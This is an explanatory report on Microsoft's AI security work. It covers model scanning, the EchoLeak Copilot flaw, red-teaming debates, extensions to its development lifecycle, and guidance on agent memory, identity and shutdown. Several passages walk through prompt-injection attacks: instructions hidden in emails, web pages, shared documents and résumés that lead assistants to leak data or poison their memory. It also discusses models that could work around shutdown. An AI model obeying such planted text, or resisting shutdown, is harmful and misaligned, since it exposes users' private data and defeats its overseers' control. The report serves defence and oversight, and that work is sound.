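Microsoft also hosts models that it didn't build and offers them to customers through its Azure AI Foundry platform. In *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft lists four scans that it runs on its "highest-visibility models" before release:

- **Malware analysis** looks for malicious code inside the model's files.
- **Vulnerability assessment** looks for known security flaws and for new ones aimed at AI models.
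- **Backdoor detection** looks for signs of tampering in the supply chain, such as hidden ways to run code or contact other computers.
- **Model integrity** checks the model's layers and other components for corruption or unauthorized changes.

Customers can see on a model's information page whether Microsoft has scanned the model. For DeepSeek R1, a prominent Chinese model, experts also examined the source code and red teams attacked the system.

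Scanning the most visible models protects the most customers, but an attacker might choose an obscure model to avoid the scans. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect everything, and tells customers to base their trust mainly on their opinion of the model's provider. The scans also don't assess whether a model gives good answers, so customers have to test it as part of their own system. Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, announced a Microsoft white paper with Nvidia on the risks of models whose weights anyone can download.

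### A serious flaw in Copilot

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could have used it to steal information Copilot could access by sending the victim an email. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs had found it in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

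EchoLeak shows that a product can go through Microsoft's review process and still have a critical flaw, not that Microsoft skipped its review of Copilot. The company's testers knew this kind of flaw well. Bullwinkel and colleagues had used a very similar situation as their introductory example, in which a scammer hides instructions in an email and an assistant that summarizes email follows them. They wrote that the red team had used such attacks in several operations to extract private data.

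Their study also explains why more testing might not have been enough. They say engineers must assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that a model given private information may reveal it. An assistant that reads incoming email and company files receives both untrusted input and private information. The safest remedy is to restrict what can happen to the model's output, because this still works when testing has missed an attack.

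EchoLeak also complicates Zunger's 2024 argument that AI doesn't change the problem of access control. He was right that Copilot searches with the user's own permissions and finds only what the user could find. But an attacker who can give Copilot instructions may benefit from those permissions, even if the company has set them all correctly.

The response was adequate, but four months is a long time for a critical flaw in a service that Microsoft can update itself. AI systems can take longer to fix than conventional software because, as Zunger has said, there may not be a known remedy yet.

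### Doubts about red teaming

Outside researchers found EchoLeak, and others have questioned how much companies' own red teams can prove. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that red-teaming exercises differed widely in their purpose, what they tested and what happened to the results. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre.

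Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and offer their study partly as a reply. They agree that red teaming can't replace standardized tests, and they ask how companies could report their methods and findings in a common form. Their study answers the charge that nobody knows what red teams do, but outsiders would need the results, or a second team's attempt at the same product, to judge how well they do it.

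Microsoft has since brought in more outsiders. In May 2026, it announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it was working with the US government on shared methods, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, which could make results easier to compare. In July, Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting specialists, including experts in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack, to join its own red teaming.

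The university gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft can't direct the research toward its products. They also seem small. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and if every lab got the same, the total would be $450,000. The gifts support independent AI safety research, but they don't pay anyone to audit Microsoft. The specialists could do more to test the company's claims because they will work on actual systems, but Microsoft has not promised to publish what they find.

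## Rules for building and using AI across the company

When Microsoft's testers find the same weakness in several products, the company can make the fix a rule for everyone who builds software there. It has kept such rules in its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) since 2004. Zunger's February 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*, announced an extension of the SDL to AI. He calls the same programme the Secure Development Lifecycle.

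### Why trust boundaries weaken

Conventional security relies on trust boundaries, the points where software receives data from a source it has no reason to trust. A bank's web form, for example, can reject anything in the date-of-birth field that isn't a date. Zunger writes that AI systems collapse these boundaries. Since a language model reads instructions and data together, no simple check can separate harmless sentences from harmful ones.

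In a follow-up post, Microsoft gives an example with two agents, AI systems that can take actions. An email agent sends a research agent a request to look something up. The research agent fetches a page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent treats that text as trustworthy and forwards confidential documents to the attacker. The usual measures of a system's health stay normal because nothing has crashed.

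Zunger also warns that attackers could tamper with training data. For example, they could teach a login system to accept a picture of a raccoon wearing a monocle for any account.

Zunger's approach has six pillars: research, policy, standards, enablement, cross-functional collaboration and continuous improvement. Researchers study new attacks, and policy and standards turn their findings into requirements and design patterns. Enablement means tools and training. Collaboration brings in people from outside security, such as interface designers, and continuous improvement means revising the rules after real incidents. These pillars differ from the six pillars of his own group, which include evaluation and incident response.

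Zunger wants SDL policies that give examples of good work, explain why a measure reduces risk, and leave teams room to adapt, rather than a checklist for engineers to follow. Microsoft is stricter in the follow-up post, where it advises companies to release a system only if it is observable, meaning that its records show what it did and why. The two positions are compatible if a rule sets the required result and lets each team choose the method. Reviewers can enforce such a rule only when they can test the result, for example by trying to reconstruct what an agent did.

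### Which of the promised guides have appeared

Zunger listed six areas and promised practical guidance on each "in the coming months". By December 2026, Microsoft had guides to four of them.

The first area is threat modelling. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to list what they need to protect, including users' trust. They should then map the real system, including its prompts, memory, tools and points of human approval, and work out how somebody could misuse it. It also tells them to assess likelihood and impact when they plan a response. This is closer to NIST's view than to Zunger's, though it doesn't necessarily involve multiplying the two, which he objects to.

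The follow-up post and a shorter guide, Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, both cover observability. Teams should record which sources a system retrieved, which tools it used and what permissions it had. They should also keep one identifier for a whole conversation, because each message in an attack like Crescendo can look harmless by itself. But a complete record of what people typed is a privacy risk, so teams must also decide what to keep and who may read it.

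The guidance on memory is the most detailed. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes an attack that takes days. A user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, the assistant saves the attacker's text in its memory, and the attacker starts receiving updates to the user's schedule. The case study is hypothetical but draws on flaws that Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror reported to Microsoft.

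Microsoft's main advice on AI memory is to save a memory only when the user intended it, record where it came from, and check it again before using it. Software outside the model should control who can access memories, and users should be able to read and delete them. Microsoft says that Copilot already filters memories for malicious instructions as it writes them and logs each update. It still describes tracing how a memory affected later answers as a goal.

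On agent identity, Microsoft has a guide to identity risks, one of seven new AI guides listed in its *Secure Future Initiative what's new*. None of the seven is specifically about publishing models or shutting systems down, though Microsoft last updated that version of the list before July. The closest match for publishing is Microsoft's *MCSB v2 artificial intelligence security*, part of a benchmark for cloud customers. It recommends a central register of approved models, automatic scans, and limits on who can change the register. The closest match for shutdown is advice on containing agents, which includes setting up a way to stop them rapidly. Petri's *Microsoft Introduces AI Containment Strategies for Secure Enterprise Adoption* summarizes that advice.

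| Area | Guidance available | What Microsoft reports doing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Short guide | Requires threat models under the SDL |
| Observability | Blog post and short guide | Has added AI observability to its development practices |
| Memory | Blog post and short guide | Filters Copilot's memories and logs updates |
| Agent identity and access | Short guide | Offers identities for agents in its products |
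| Model publishing | Benchmark controls only | Scans and monitors models it hosts |
| Shutdown | A recommendation within broader advice | Nothing specific in these guides |

### AI in the July 2026 progress report

Most of what Microsoft highlights about AI in its fourth and latest SFI progress report concerns using it for defence. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) describes a system of several agents that examines a cloud service's source code, identity settings, network and running state together to find weaknesses that an attacker could combine. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so it raises few false alarms, but that figure doesn't show how many weaknesses it missed.

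Microsoft also added more than 100 detections of suspicious activity this year, raising the total from over 250 in the November 2025 report to over 350. It fixed more than 550,000 critical and high-risk vulnerabilities in open-source software, and automation now patches about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in containers, the packages in which cloud software runs.

According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and 12 have made significant progress. That makes 18, compared with 29 in the tables for November 2025. Microsoft may have merged or dropped some, since it says objectives can change.

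The company's summaries contain much less about the security of its own AI systems. Microsoft reports that phishing-resistant sign-in protects 99.97% of its user and device pairs, but gives no equivalent figure for agents with their own identities. It also doesn't report the share of its AI systems that produce adequate logs, although it advises other companies to track this in its observability guide. These figures would be the best evidence that extending the SDL has changed how Microsoft builds products.

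### Access rules for agents

In March 2026, Microsoft published *Applying security fundamentals to AI*, a post with advice for companies that use AI, whether or not they build it. Microsoft lists it among Zunger's posts, but the text refers to him by his first name, so he probably had a co-author. The post treats AI as software that, like any other, needs an identity and permissions. Four of its recommendations matter most for agents.

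An agent should have its own identity, either as a service or derived from the user it works for. If it signs in as an employee, investigators can't tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee deleted a file, and the company can't cut off the agent without also locking out the employee. ITPro's *Microsoft ramps up zero trust capabilities amid agentic AI push* reported that Microsoft was extending its identity and security products to agents for this purpose.

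Under the rule of **least agency**, an agent should get only the capabilities and interfaces its job needs. This goes further than the older rule of least privilege, which limits what a user or program can reach. An assistant that summarizes one person's email may need access to the whole mailbox, but it doesn't need a way to send messages.

**Ordinary software with fixed rules, not AI, should decide who can see what.** In the bank-loan example, the database should refuse to release an applicant's file to the wrong officer. Telling the model to keep the file private is not enough, because someone may get it to ignore the instruction.

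**Protection against indirect prompt injection.** Some job applicants now hide instructions in their résumés, using white-on-white text to tell any AI system that reads it to call them an excellent fit. Microsoft recommends Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Shields, which is meant to detect attacks. Companies should also test their systems with malicious input.

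The fourth measure is the least reliable because Zunger and his co-authors consider prompt injection inherent in language models. The other three limit the damage when a filter fails. A hiring assistant that can't send offers won't hire anyone because of white text, but it can still recommend the wrong person, which no access rule will prevent.

Permissions also need review whenever the model changes, because an upgraded agent may be able to do far more with the same permissions. The March post describes model capabilities as changing more slowly than before, but OpenAI's figures for its own agents suggest otherwise. Microsoft's products have since become more cautious. In October, *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on tools that treat agents as insider threats.

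### Searching for leaks with Copilot

Copilot makes files easier to find, including files that somebody shared too widely years ago. The March post suggests using Copilot to find these mistakes. A tester uses an ordinary employee's account to ask Researcher about a project the employee shouldn't know about. Researcher is a mode of Microsoft 365 Copilot that investigates a question in depth.

Suppose a company plans to buy a rival and calls the plan Project Juniper. The tester asks Researcher what Project Juniper is, and it replies with the rival's name. The search steps it reports lead to a slide deck on a site that the whole company can read. The tester confirms that the name is in the deck, gets the owner to restrict the site, and asks again. This time Researcher finds the name in a finance manager's shared calendar. Copilot caused neither leak, and if the company had only blocked the question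 in Copilot, people could still have found the name in both places through ordinary search.

Microsoft recommends keeping a list of secret subjects and checking them every week. The list would be valuable to a spy, so few people should have it. A test account with an employee's typical permissions is also safer than a real employee's account, where the questions might remain in the chat history. But a test account won't have the files that colleagues shared with individual employees, so the company should test several kinds of account. The tester should also ask whether the company is planning any acquisitions, because a curious employee may not know a deal's code name.

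The check takes little effort, and a positive result is easy to verify. A negative result is less conclusive because Researcher can miss a document and can search only the places Copilot can access.

Microsoft doesn't say in the post that it runs this check on itself. It offers the four access rules as advice too, and doesn't report how many of its own agents follow them. It does say that it keeps monitoring other companies' models after the initial scans, and isolates those models so that their makers can't see customers' data.

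### Small tools and heavy reviews

On Afternoon Cyber Tea in June 2025, Zunger said the biggest challenge for AI governance frameworks is their assumption that software comes from large projects with many compliance checks. Employees can increasingly get a small tool or agent by asking a computer for it. He called this democratization of development both the obvious opportunity and the obvious threat, since even the average software engineer doesn't have the instincts to make a system secure.

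If 100,000 employees each made one agent a month and each review took an hour, a company would need about 625 full-time reviewers. Most of the agents would be trivial, and many employees would avoid review by not reporting theirs.

On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024), Zunger spoke of evaluating "every system that goes out the door". An agent that sorts one employee's expenses stays inside the company, so Microsoft can vet every product individually, as he promised, and handle internal tools some other way. The distinction is harder to maintain when the employee shares the agent with 500 colleagues or lets it answer customers' emails. If such an agent can hurt someone, it falls within the scope of Zunger's team even if nobody submits it for review.

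In the long term, Zunger wants to replace review by having the software frameworks in which people build agents "do the work of security for the user". Microsoft could then review a framework once, and every agent built in it would start with its own identity, limited tools and logs. The company has begun selling parts of this. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reports that a development kit for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, adds access control, observability and compliance features. Some employees will build agents outside these frameworks, and Microsoft's *AI and agents* announces previews of features for finding these "shadow" agents, including ones that run on an employee's own computer.

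Until the frameworks are good enough, Zunger wants security chiefs to provide training and start with strong oversight, then allow more as they learn what is safe. Puneet Ghanshani, a chief architect at Microsoft, would keep the reviews. In *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, he advises companies to put every new agent through their existing governance and compliance workflows. The two could agree if most agents passed an automatic check and only some went to a person. Human review would make sense, for example, for agents that send messages outside the company, spend money, handle sensitive records, or acquire many users.

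Frameworks can't replace the judgement that goes into a safety plan. A manager could build a tool for ranking job applicants that has perfect permissions and complete logs but still ranks them unfairly. Zunger compares the present enthusiasm to the early hopes for COBOL, a programming language designed to look like English. The hard part of programming turned out to be working out exactly what you wanted. He thinks AI may help by asking people questions until they are clear about what they want. A framework could include similar questions about what a tool is for, whom it could hurt and what its owner would do if it did. The answers would make a short safety plan without a meeting.

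### Is AI fundamentally different?

In May 2025, Zunger wrote that technologies like AI "don't fundamentally change the way we design for safety". Nine months later, he called AI cyberthreats "fundamentally different".

The best way to reconcile the two posts is to say that established methods can handle AI's new threats. Hidden instructions in a payslip can mislead a language model, though they are no danger to software that only reads the salary field. The bank can still deal with them through an ordinary safety plan. The March 2026 post takes this middle position. It describes the basic security concerns as the same but warns that AI confuses data with instructions. The two posts also had different audiences. Zunger wrote the first to help organizations adopt AI safely, and the second to explain why Microsoft was changing its rules.

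This does not explain the February post's claims about design. Programmers have long prevented a common attack on databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Zunger writes that AI challenges this way of making input safe, and that traditional threat models fail to account for attacks such as prompt injection. If a standard design technique no longer works, AI has changed how engineers design for safety, at least at the level of technique.

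Zunger could reply that people can't reliably separate commands from data either, and organizations have always had to design around them. That defends his general principles well, but it also means software engineers now need methods they used to leave to managers and auditors, which is a bigger change than a return to basics.

### Shutting an AI system down

Zunger's sixth area, shutdown, has the least guidance and may be the hardest to improvise during an emergency. He describes the goal as safe termination under adverse conditions. Ghanshani recommends kill switches that let administrators immediately isolate or stop a misbehaving agent, but stopping one process may not be enough. The agent may have given work to other agents, scheduled tasks, or saved a malicious instruction that it will read when it restarts. The shutdown may also interrupt the agent halfway through moving a customer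 database.

A useful guide would therefore need to put the steps in order. An operator could first revoke the agent's credentials, then stop its running processes and any tasks it had delegated, and isolate its memory. Someone would then have to find the unfinished work and decide whether to complete or reverse it. The guide should also say who can authorize the shutdown, and teams should rehearse it.

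In September 2026, Microsoft introduced a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

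The code sets out how a model should behave, but a shutdown mechanism has to work even when the model doesn't follow the code. The code is still useful, because a model that accepts being stopped is less likely to try to bypass the switch, and a rule to fail rather than break limits addresses the conduct that the UK AI Security Institute saw in its July test. But Microsoft's advice on memory is to enforce boundaries outside the model, and the same reasoning applies to shutdown. The code also covers only Microsoft's models, while the company's products and cloud platform run many from other developers. For those, Microsoft and its customers will need a switch that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.
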